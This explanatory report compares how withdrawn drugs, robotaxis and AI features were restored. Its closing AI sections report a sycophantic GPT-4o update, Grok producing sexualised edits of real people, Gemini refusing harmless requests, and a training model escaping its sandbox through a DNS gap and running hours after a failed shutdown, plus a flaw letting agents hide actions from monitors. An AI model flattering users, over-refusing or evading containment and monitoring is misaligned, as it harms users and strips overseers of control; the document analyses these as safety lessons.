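The FDA brought natalizumab back in steps. It let a clinical trial resume in February 2006 and consulted its advisers in March. Psychiatric Times reports that FDA staff still considered the risk "not well quantified", but all 12 members of the advisory panel voted to bring the drug back. Five of them opposed offering it as a first treatment, and the FDA's decision was closer to their view. The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* explains that the approval of 5 June 2006 was for patients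 who had not done well on other treatments or could not tolerate them. They were to take it alone, because other drugs that affect the immune system might add to the risk. Both multiple sclerosis patients with PML had been in a trial that combined natalizumab with such a drug.

According to FDAnews (2006), the agency acknowledged that patients would continue to die from the drug's effects even with these limits. It had decided that the benefit to this narrower group justified a risk about as large as the researchers had measured.

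### Access that needs renewing

Natalizumab returned under a programme called TOUCH, set out in the FDA's *Tysabri Risk Minimization Action Plan*. Only registered doctors could prescribe the drug, only registered pharmacies and infusion centres could supply it, and only enrolled patients could receive it. Each patient signed a form acknowledging the risk of PML. Before every infusion, staff confirmed that the patient's authorisation was current and completed a checklist, which they faxed to Biogen within a day. Doctors examined patients three and six months after the first infusion and every six months after that, and decided twice a year whether to continue treatment. Biogen had to report each confirmed case of PML to the FDA within 15 days.

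At first the programme could do little to prevent PML. In 2006 the FDA said that nobody could predict who would get it and that no treatment existed, so the programme mainly helped doctors detect cases early and researchers count them. *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* reports three more cases by 2008 and 42 by March 2010. The FDA (2012) reported a total of 201 cases among about 96,600 patients worldwide by January 2012, or 2.1 per 1,000, twice the estimate used to justify the drug's return.

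The original estimate may have been right for the trial patients, who had taken natalizumab for about a year and a half on average, but the risk turned out to be much higher after two years. The researchers had warned in 2006 that they did not know the risk of longer treatment. A risk estimate applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. Patients who do well on a drug tend to stay on it, so they can end up taking it for longer than the trial patients did.

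### A test that sorted patients by risk

Later research found out which patients were in most danger. About 55% of multiple sclerosis patients on natalizumab have antibodies to the JC virus, which means they have been exposed to it. Researchers had blood samples taken before diagnosis from 54 patients who developed PML, and all 54 had the antibodies. In January 2012 the FDA cleared a commercial antibody test and added these estimates to the drug's label for patients who test positive:

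| Time on natalizumab | No earlier drug that suppresses immunity | Earlier drug that suppresses immunity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 24 months | Under 1 per 1,000 | 2 per 1,000 |
| 25 to 48 months | 4 per 1,000 | 11 per 1,000 |

*Risk of Natalizumab-Associated Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy* (Bloomgren, Richman and colleagues, 2012) estimated the risk for patients without antibodies at 0.09 per 1,000 or less. The risk in the highest-risk group was therefore more than 100 times that in the lowest, and the average of 2.1 per 1,000 was a poor guide for either. Although the drug had not changed, doctors could use the test to decide which patients should stay on it.

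A single antibody test is not enough, because patients can acquire antibodies during treatment. Glenn, Berger and McEntire (2025), in *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy*, cite a study in which 10.9% of patients who began without antibodies later acquired them. They report advice to repeat the test about every six months and to stop the drug when the antibody level passes a set limit. That limit also depends on which test is used. When 39 patients switched to a near-copy of natalizumab that came with a different antibody test, the share who tested positive rose from 13% to 52%. The two tests may give different readings for the same patient, in which case doctors who keep the old limit with the new test will stop treating some patients needlessly.

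Sorting patients has not brought the overall rate down to the original estimate either. The rate was 3.43 per 1,000 in February 2024, though that figure includes everyone treated before the test existed. The controls also remain twenty years after natalizumab's return. A 2026 FDA letter shows that Tyruko, a near-copy of the drug, is still under a restricted programme.

Fewer patients used natalizumab after its return than its makers had expected. In *Halo and spillover effect illustrations for selected beneficial medical devices and drugs*, Kerger, Bernal and colleagues (2016) treat this as an example of the stigma that can follow a withdrawal regardless of later evidence. Stigma may have played a part, but doctors also had good reason to be cautious while PML cases were rising.

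### Alosetron

Alosetron (Lotronex) returned to the market even though the evidence against it had grown. The FDA approved it in February 2000 for women with irritable bowel syndrome whose main symptom was diarrhoea. In some patients it reduced the blood supply to part of the bowel, a condition called ischaemic colitis, and in others it caused constipation so severe that the bowel became blocked or burst. Its manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, withdrew it that November. By then the FDA had received five reports of deaths among women taking it.

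In *Letter Regarding Lotronex from Dr. Janet Woodcock*, Woodcock (2000) told patients who had written to the FDA that the agency had offered to keep alosetron on sale under restricted distribution, but Glaxo Wellcome chose to withdraw it. The drug returned in June 2002 under much the same kind of arrangement. Severely ill patients had gone without it for a year and a half, though the FDA had seen no need to withdraw it.

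The FDA (2002) published new figures with its decision:

| Complication | Cases known in November 2000 | Cases known in March 2002 | Surgery | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic colitis | 49 | 84 | 11 | 2 |
| Severe constipation | 21 | 113 | 34 | 2 |

The last two columns refer to the cases known in March 2002. Most of the additional cases must have been women who took the drug before its withdrawal and whose doctors reported the harm late. An authority that looked only at the number of cases would have kept alosetron off the market.

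The FDA reapproved the drug only for women who had severe symptoms and had not been helped by conventional treatment. Fewer than 5% of irritable bowel syndrome cases are severe, and only some of those involve mainly diarrhoea. These women often could not leave home without fear of incontinence, so they had far more to gain from the drug than women with mild symptoms. In the threshold formula, the restriction raised B, the loss from going without the product, while the danger to each patient stayed about the same.

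Public Citizen's *Letter on Dangers of Alosetron (Lotronex)* argued against the drug's return. The consumer group quoted an internal FDA memo from November 2000, which reported "no known risk factors" for either complication and concluded that early warning was not feasible. If that was right, doctors could not select patients who would be safe. This is a strong objection to any claim that the restrictions made alosetron safer to take, but a weaker one to the FDA's main argument, because a patient with a disabling illness may reasonably accept a risk that nobody can reduce.

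The controls also failed to stop doctors outside the programme from prescribing the drug. Pink Sheet's *GSK Lotronex* (2004) reports that these doctors wrote 20% of prescriptions. By February 2004 the FDA had received reports of eight cases of ischaemic colitis and five of severe constipation since the drug's return, with no deaths. The agency pointed out that few people might be taking the drug. Without knowing how many were, it could not tell whether the small number of reports reflected lower risk or lower use.

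The FDA later removed the controls gradually. Its *Lotronex (alosetron hydrochloride) Information* explains that in 2016 the agency made prescriber training voluntary and stopped requiring a special sticker on each prescription. It then found that reports of harm stayed stable and that the rate of ischaemic colitis among new users between 2016 and 2020 matched the rate on the label. Use of the drug was falling, and surveys indicated that doctors understood the risks. The agency then ended the programme, in 2023 according to *A Review of Pharmacologic and Non-Pharmacologic Therapies*. That review says alosetron had turned out to be safer than people first thought, whereas the FDA reasoned more modestly that the danger remained but loosening the controls had not made it worse.

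### Restricted programmes as a legal power

TOUCH and the first alosetron programme were arrangements between the FDA and individual companies. In 2007 Congress gave the agency a general power to require such programmes, called risk evaluation and mitigation strategies. *Don't sell out safety* (Worthy, 2016) describes the strictest form, in which the FDA can require special training for doctors, certification for pharmacies, treatment only in certain places such as hospitals, test results before each supply, regular monitoring, or a register of every patient. A company that breaks the rules may have to pay between $250,000 and $10 million, and the FDA can have the drug removed from the market.

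The agency can also relax a programme that is stricter than necessary. According to Worthy, it had authorised 222 programmes and in 2011 began releasing 145 of the less dangerous drugs from theirs. Only 12 of the 107 new medicines approved between 2012 and 2015 needed a programme. A regulator that never removed such controls would impose a growing burden on doctors for drugs that no longer needed them.

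Safety was a good reason to restrict who received the drug. The main objection is that the manufacturer runs the programme, so a company that profits from keeping competitors out controls who can obtain the drug. Makers of cheaper generic versions complained that brand-name companies used this control to refuse them the samples they needed for testing. Worthy, who worked for an advocacy group, called the complaint unfounded and warned that forced sales would endanger patients. Congress disagreed, and in 2019 passed a law that lets generic manufacturers sue for samples.

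### Tegaserod

Tegaserod (Zelnorm), a drug for irritable bowel syndrome with constipation, took far longer to return. The FDA approved it in 2002 and asked Novartis to stop selling it in March 2007. In the pooled results of 29 trials, 13 of 11,614 patients on the drug had a heart attack, a stroke or severe chest pain from poor blood flow to the heart, compared with 1 of 7,031 on a placebo. If the drug had no effect, the chance of at least 13 of the 14 events falling in the tegaserod group would be only a little over 1%. There was also a plausible mechanism. Tack, Camilleri and colleagues (2012), in *Systematic review*, note that tegaserod acts on receptors besides the one it targets in the gut, and that researchers have suggested this as the cause of the events.

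In July 2007 the FDA allowed limited access to tegaserod for women under 55 who had no known heart problems and no satisfactory alternative. From 2009, according to Tack and colleagues, it was available only for emergency use. In 2019 the agency approved it again for women under 65 with no history of heart attack, stroke or angina. By then, outside experts had re-examined the trial records without knowing who had taken the drug, and confirmed fewer of the events.

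Both the evidence and the permitted users had therefore changed. Novartis had said that all the patients with events already had heart disease or risk factors for it. Excluding patients with heart disease could therefore reduce the risk itself, which narrowing alosetron's use could not. But the evidence for the new group was thin. A group defined by excluding people like the few who were harmed will look safe partly because of how it was chosen. A new trial in low-risk women would have been a better test, though it would have needed tens of thousands of patients to detect events this rare.

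Alfasigma, which then sold tegaserod, took the drug off the US market again in 2022 for business reasons unrelated to safety. Patients had found other treatments during its earlier 12-year absence.

### Metamizole in Sweden

Sweden reinstated the medicine metamizole based on a risk estimate that did not predict what happened there. Metamizole relieves pain and fever but can cause agranulocytosis, a sudden loss of the white blood cells that fight infection. Sweden withdrew the drug in 1974. An international study later estimated the risk at about one case per 1.1 million weeks of use, according to *Metamizole-induced agranulocytosis (MIA)*, and Sweden reinstated the drug in 1995. Doctors there documented 14 cases between then and 1999. A Swedish study calculated one case per 1,439 prescriptions, and the country withdrew metamizole again.

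The two estimates use different units, but no plausible conversion reconciles them. If a typical prescription lasted two weeks, the international figure would imply one case per 550,000 prescriptions, and the Swedish rate would be about 380 times as high. *Pharmacogenetics of metamizole-induced agranulocytosis* cautions that studies reporting high rates were often small and sometimes failed to distinguish agranulocytosis from other blood disorders, which could explain some of the gap. The true risk may also differ between populations, a possibility that Onakpoya and colleagues mention as one reason countries reach different decisions.

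Scientists still disagree about how often metamizole causes agranulocytosis. *Metamizole-induced agranulocytosis from a German intensive care perspective* cites estimates ranging from one case in 1,500 treatments to one in a million. Germany's use of the drug rose more than tenfold between 1997 and 2023, while several other countries ban it.

Sweden could have tested the international estimate with a small, monitored return before relying on it. If the authorities had first allowed 5,000 prescriptions, with blood tests for every patient, they would have expected three or four cases at the rate Sweden later found, with only a 3% chance of seeing none. At the international rate, even one case would have been very surprising. The test could therefore have shown which rate was closer to the truth for Swedish patients, and exposed far fewer people if it was the higher one. Ordinary reporting took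 four years to catch the problem.

### California's permits and Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, repaired its driverless cars but never regained its permits, even though carmakers can change their product, which might make a driverless car easier to bring back than a medicine.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing driverless cars and for offering them to the public. The DMV can suspend a permit if it finds that the cars are not safe to operate, if the company has misrepresented safety information, or if the company's conduct makes testing an unreasonable risk. The suspension takes effect immediately when public safety requires it. It has no fixed term, and the company can use the permit again only after correcting the problems and satisfying the DMV.

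On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, then stopped. It then misclassified the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended with the first stop and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole recording.

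On 24 October the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. It gave Cruise the steps for applying to get the permits back but set no date. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver.

About two weeks after the suspension, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed how their software responds after a collision. Repairing trust took much longer. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to show regulators the full video but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. Nobody from Cruise had said anything to the officials about the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, and did not find that the staff had set out to deceive them. Cruise's written report to NHTSA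 had also left out the dragging. In 2024 the company paid a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports. That November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed other senior managers. It returned to some cities with human drivers at the wheel. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money the business would need. The suspension was therefore not the only cause of Cruise's closure, but it gave competitors more than a year to expand.

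The DMV had good reason to treat Cruise's misleading account as a safety problem in itself, because a regulator depends on the company for recordings, logs and explanations of repairs. A favourable report is not evidence of safety if the company would have sent the same report about unsafe cars. After October 2023 the DMV had to question everything else Cruise had told it, and a software update could not resolve those doubts.

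### Waymo's freeway suspensions

California imposed a narrower restriction on Waymo in 2026. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every state but kept its cars running on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week.

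This was Waymo's second nationwide freeway pause of the year, and the company had already recalled cars over ramp closures. The later incidents suggest that its changes had dealt with some ways of entering a closed road but not with the general problem of recognising a closure however road crews mark it. Waymo still had no final repair at the end of November. Before freeway service returns a second time, Waymo needs evidence that its cars can recognise closures in general, because replaying the known incidents would show only that they no longer make those particular mistakes.

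Waymo's strongest argument for a quick return is its overall record. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that advantage holds on freeways, banning the cars could cause injuries, because some passengers will travel with human drivers instead.

Waymo's record provides little evidence about this fault. The company opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of the miles in its record were probably on city streets. The average is also a poor guide to rare situations in which a car might hit road workers on foot. None of the 11 known entries into closed lanes injured anyone, but that is consistent with a chance of injury as high as 24% per entry.

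The two risks may be of similar size. Suppose the 11 entries happened over 10 million freeway miles, and human drivers have one injury crash every two million miles there. Moving all that travel to human drivers would add about four injury crashes, if the 82% advantage applies. At a 24% chance each, two or three of the 11 entries would be expected to injure someone. On these invented figures, keeping the cars on freeways would be slightly better. But the ban looks better if many passengers stay in Waymo's cars and take slower streets, or if hitting a group of workers at speed would be much worse than an ordinary crash. Waymo has the freeway mileage and passenger data to replace these guesses, and it would be sensible to publish them as part of its case for return.

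The overall record is much better evidence for letting the city service continue. California restricted the cars where the fault occurs and kept a service that appears to prevent injuries. It had not made that distinction with Cruise, but in that case the DMV distrusted the company's account as well as its cars' behaviour.

### Conditions for return

Natalizumab returned mainly because its risk had been measured. The risk didn't have to be low, but the estimate had to come from a search that could have found many more cases, and regulators had to keep checking it as patients took the drug for longer. The metamizole estimate also came from a large study, but nobody had tested that estimate on a small scale in Sweden before the drug went back on general sale.

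Narrowing the group of users may exclude the people most likely to be harmed, as with tegaserod and, once the blood test existed, natalizumab. Or it may keep the product available to the people who need it most, as with alosetron. A company or regulator should say which it intends, because the first requires evidence about who is at risk and the second requires evidence about how well people manage without the product.

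Controlled access makes such a limit effective only if someone enforces it, and a fifth of alosetron's prescriptions came from outside its programme. It also makes monitoring far more informative, because a register records how many people use the drug. With TOUCH, regulators could calculate the rate of cases among users, whereas for the first years after alosetron's return they had mainly a count of cases.

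Candour matters for all the other conditions because the maker usually supplies most of the evidence for them. But it is not enough by itself, since reporting the closed-lane fault did not repair Waymo's cars. A company that is open about a product's dangers should still keep it off the market while it remains dangerous.

These cases can't prove that the conditions lead to a safe return, because few products come back. Worst Pills, Best Pills News, a consumer newsletter, listed 20 drugs approved in the United States after 1992 and withdrawn for safety reasons by October 2010. Only three had returned, all with much more restricted use. A manufacturer is unlikely to pay for new studies and a monitoring programme unless it expects to succeed and to sell enough of the drug afterwards, so the drugs that return are those with determined patients, few good alternatives or a large market. Some of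 the other 17 might have met the same conditions if someone had funded the studies and monitoring.

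## AI features that were withdrawn, and what brought them back

Withdrawn AI features have usually come back within months, sooner than most withdrawn medicines that returned, but the features' makers have published much less evidence that the fault was gone. Some features came back with a repair or a promise to a regulator, and one came back because its users missed it.

### A flattering update to GPT-4o

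On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, the chatbot's main model. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger, ChatGPT answered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew," according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which credits Bloomberg.

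OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the April update's sycophancy to training. In reinforcement learning, reward signals score a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

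Before the launch, OpenAI tested the update on stored questions about subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and the company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, discourages it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model clearly had different goals from the ones OpenAI wanted.

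Experienced staff had also tried the new version. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody identified the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and its figures, and launched the update because the trial users liked it. It later described this as "the wrong call".

The ratings deserved little weight because OpenAI had used thumbs-up data both to train the update and to judge it, so the trial partly measured whether the training had worked. A flattering model would also be likely to get good ratings. Suppose an update has an 80% chance of good ratings if it is balanced and a 90% chance if it is sycophantic, and that testers are three times as likely to feel uneasy about it if it is sycophantic. If OpenAI had initially put the chance of sycophancy at 10%, the good ratings and the testers' unease together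 should have raised its estimate to about 27%. These figures are invented, but they show how mostly favourable results can raise the estimated probability of a fault.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and watched how people used the new version for two days. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the written instructions that the model receives with every request, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version first, according to The Decoder (2025). The company acted within four days of releasing the update, but its testers had been uneasy before that, and it has not said how long before.

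OpenAI could easily roll back the April update because it had a nearly identical model to return to. It had not tested that earlier model for sycophancy before release either, so the main evidence in the model's favor was that people had been using it without a comparable outcry. OpenAI did not restore the April update.

The company also changed its rules for releasing models:

- Invented facts, deception, unreliability and personality problems can each block a launch, even if the only evidence is the impression of expert testers and the A/B results look good.
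- The release process includes tests for sycophancy.
- Some updates first go to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and lists their known limitations.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because of deception by the model, so a behavioural problem can now stop a launch. But these rules concern release, and OpenAI did not say how much sycophancy in a model already in use would lead to another rollback.

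In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said little more than that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called that post "relatively thin" and compared the later, fuller account to a good engineering report on an outage. But that account gave no figures from the A/B test or measurements of sycophancy before and after the rollback. Fortune reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's written instructions from both versions, which let outsiders compare them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* identified areas that might need more oversight after the episode. One obvious area is the number of vulnerable users the update affected, which nobody outside OpenAI could estimate.

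### Apple's news summaries and Gemini's pictures of people

Apple was much slower to act on a more obvious fault. In late 2024 its newest iPhones began using AI to condense several notifications into one short summary. The summary appeared under the name of the app that had sent the notifications, so readers could mistake Apple's errors for the publisher's. On 21 November a summary of New York Times alerts reported that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been arrested, when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for his arrest. In December a summary of BBC alerts falsely reported that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC announced on 13 December that it had complained to Apple.

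In early January 2025 Apple promised only to make it clearer which notifications were summaries. After further errors, it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps on 16 January, eight weeks after the Netanyahu error. Because the AI ran on the phone, Apple could not switch it off from a server. The suspension reached beta testers first, then other users through a software update on 27 January. Anyone who did not install the update kept the feature.

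Apple brought back news summaries in September 2025 with the next major version of the iPhone's software. Users could now choose whether to have their news summarised. Apple warned them that a summary might change the meaning of a headline, and showed summaries in italics. It did not publish an error rate for the old summaries or the new ones, so outsiders could not tell whether errors had become rarer.

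Apple's warning helped readers who noticed it to doubt false headlines, which made the feature safer for them. But false headlines also harm the publishers whose names appear on them and the people the headlines are about, none of whom had agreed to the risk. A user's consent is a good reason to restore a feature only if most of the harm falls on that user.

Google acted faster and kept its feature off for almost as long. In February 2024 its chatbot, Gemini, produced pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms and of American founding fathers who were not white. Google admitted the problem on 21 February, as complaints spread online, and the next day stopped Gemini from producing pictures of people, while still letting it draw everything else.

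Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, said the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people without accounting for requests where this was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests. Google could not simply reverse the tuning, because an untuned model might show nearly every doctor as a white man. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI research, hoped the feature would return within a couple of weeks.

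On 28 August, six months after withdrawing the feature, Google announced that Gemini would again generate pictures of people, using a new image model, Imagen 3. It would be available at first to paying customers using English. Gemini would not produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, or any pictures of children. Users could repeat the requests that had caused the outcry, but Google did not publish how often the new model still got historical scenes wrong.

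The pictures had caused offence and ridicule, but little of the lasting damage that justifies keeping a product off the market for a long time. Another embarrassment might have hurt Google much more than anyone else. If so, Google kept the feature withdrawn for so long because bad publicity had made it too cautious, which is the opposite of the problem in most drug and car cases.

### Government blocks on ChatGPT and Grok

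On 20 March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It cited the leak, the lack of a legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model, ChatGPT's false statements about people, and the absence of any age check. In response, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The authority later published the conditions for its return.

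On 11 April the authority decided what OpenAI would have to do:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data
- let people object to the use of their data and have false statements about them corrected or deleted, even if they had never used ChatGPT
- base its use of data for training on consent or legitimate interest, instead of on a contract with the user
- ask users their age, and later introduce a proper system of age verification
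- run a public information campaign

Most of the authority's requirements were due by 30 April. OpenAI had until 31 May to submit a plan for age verification and until 30 September to carry it out. The authority was therefore willing to let ChatGPT return before OpenAI had met every requirement, with deadlines for the rest.

ChatGPT came back on 28 April, after four weeks. OpenAI had added the notice, an objection form and a question about age. It said that, for technical reasons, it could not yet correct false statements, and offered to delete them instead. The authority accepted this and continued its investigation. This return was easier to check than most because anyone could see the notice, the form and the age question. But a user could lie about their age, and none of the conditions required ChatGPT to make fewer false statements about people.

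The block also provided unusually good evidence of how much losing a tool disrupts its users' work. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the coding output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for ways around the block rose at the same time, so some programmers may have recovered by evading it instead of finding another way to work.

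The blocks on Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that also answers requests on the social network X, concerned a more direct harm. In late December 2025, many users began asking it to edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in underwear or sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

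On 9 January xAI limited image requests on X to paying subscribers, so fewer people could make such pictures, but the practice continued. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia the day after, about two weeks after the requests had become common. On 14 January X announced that it would stop Grok's account on the platform from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The Philippines blocked Grok shortly afterwards.

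| Country | Block began | Block lifted | Undertaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | Mid-January 2026 | About a week later | xAI would remove the image-editing tools that concerned officials |
| Malaysia | 11 January 2026 | 23 January 2026 | X had put extra safety measures in place |
| Indonesia | 10 January 2026 | 1 February 2026 | X described in a letter the steps it was taking against misuse |

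All three governments said they would keep monitoring the service, and Indonesia made its decision conditional, saying it would block Grok again if there were further violations. The governments described the commitments in general terms and did not publish tests of whether the new limits worked.

There was reason to doubt that X's limits on Grok worked. In the second half of January, after X had announced them, journalists asked the chatbot to sexualise photographs of colleagues and told it that the colleagues had not consented. Grok complied with more than half of the requests. Far fewer such images were appearing on X by then, so the limits had some effect. Still, an authority that had blocked Grok could have run the same test in an afternoon before lifting the block.

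Italy published its conditions with dates, but they mostly concerned the company's legal duties. The commitments on Grok addressed the harm itself, but the public could not check them. An authority could do both by publishing its conditions and including a test for the fault.

People in Italy and Malaysia could still reach the blocked chatbots through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. A national block on Grok also does little to protect a woman if someone in another country edits her picture, so its main effect was probably to pressure the company.

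### The return of GPT-4o at users' request

OpenAI removed GPT-4o for ordinary product reasons and restored it without new evidence that it was safe. When the company launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it made the new model the default in ChatGPT and removed the older ones from the model menu, though outside firms could still use GPT-4o through the API. Many ChatGPT users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others said they had lost a friend or companion.

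The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to let paying subscribers use GPT-4o again, and within a week all of them could select it. Altman wrote that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technology, and that suddenly removing models they relied on for their work had been a mistake.

Some of the complaints were about GPT-5, which was supposed to choose automatically between a fast model and a slower, more careful one. This mechanism failed for part of launch day, and Altman acknowledged that the failure made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent. Users may therefore have been comparing GPT-4o with a faulty replacement. OpenAI could have fixed GPT-5 and waited to see how many people still wanted GPT-4o.

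OpenAI reported that, when given prompts designed to elicit flattery, GPT-4o gave sycophantic answers in 14.5% of cases, and GPT-5, the model OpenAI had chosen to replace it, did so in under 6%. The company restored GPT-4o three months after the rollback, but did not base that decision on a finding that the model's remaining sycophancy was acceptable. The return could still be justified, because GPT-4o had been in use for more than a year and flattering answers are often harmless.

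Users' reliance on a product can be a good reason to bring it back. In the threshold formula, reliance increases B, the loss from going without the capability, just as severe symptoms did for the women who took alosetron. People who use a model for work usually need time to adapt, and a company can give them that time by announcing the removal in advance and keeping the old model available until a fixed date.

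Emotional attachment is harder to interpret because it may be part of the harm. If GPT-4o is good company for a lonely person, their distress at losing it belongs in B. If it has displaced that person's friends, the same distress is a symptom of dependence and belongs in L, the loss from leaving a faulty product in use. Both kinds of user will protest, and a company can't distinguish them by the number or intensity of the protests.

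OpenAI could have followed volunteers for several weeks after the removal to see whether they felt better or worse and whether they spent more time with other people, but it brought GPT-4o back too soon for that. In October 2025 the company estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million it then had, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In November seven lawsuits alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged dependence, delusions or suicide. The lawsuits do not establish cause, but they allege the kind of harm that attachment can conceal.

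The FDA limited alosetron to patients who needed it, but OpenAI limited GPT-4o to people who paid. Payment may partly reflect how much a person wants the model, but it does not distinguish people who need it for work from people it is harming.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. It reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which, given ChatGPT's size, probably meant several hundred thousand people. Some of them protested again, but OpenAI went ahead. By then, users had had six months to try the alternatives, so the removal disrupted most of them much less than the earlier, sudden one.

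### OpenAI's pause of its internal models

In September 2026 OpenAI paused work on its most capable models. Because the models were internal, the company did not have to weigh customers' reliance on them, but it had to decide what evidence would justify resuming work. It had faced the same question twice that summer.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that the company paused staff access to a model trained for long tasks. The model had failed in ways that tests before its internal release had missed, and the company used those failures to design new tests. A second pause came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the company's latest models and restrictions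 on other research. OpenAI reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume, and gave priority to safety research. The announcement does not mention any customers losing access.

OpenAI also introduced stricter monitoring that summer. If the system reported a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitors examined a model's internal activity, its actions and its written reasoning. Fortune (2026) points out that written reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's goals, a weakness OpenAI said it had tried to reduce in training.

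The new controls failed within about a month. On 20 September a model was searching a stored copy of the web as part of a training task. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the model found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. It reached the live internet and used a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring detected the breach in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

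OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected the breach, but detection did not stop it. A safety case for a system that can escape also needs evidence that a person or an automated system will respond when a breach is detected.

OpenAI stopped the affected training run that day and later extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It set two conditions for resuming: it would verify that it had closed the gap, and it would have testers attack the system to look for others. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes a looser version, that OpenAI would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". That version relies on the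 company's judgment of its own confidence, whereas an outsider with access could have checked whether it had met the two conditions.

OpenAI resumed frontier AI training on 1 October but barred live internet access. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company first had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. They also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI also resumed internal use of the models.

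This was better evidence than a test of only the original gap, because the agents were looking for any way out. The Brotli discovery suggests that they searched thoroughly. But finding several new flaws also implies that the environment had been less secure than OpenAI believed, and fixing them does not show how many remain. To estimate that, OpenAI would need to repeat the exercise until capable attackers stopped finding flaws, and report how hard the attackers had tried.

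OpenAI told the public about the tests and the resumption three weeks after training restarted, and the evidence came from the company. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but as of late October they had not verified the fixes.

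During the pause, OpenAI also proposed a more general standard. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning on a frontier model. It described full safety cases as an aspiration, and OpenAI resumed training three days later, so the company probably did not have a complete safety case.

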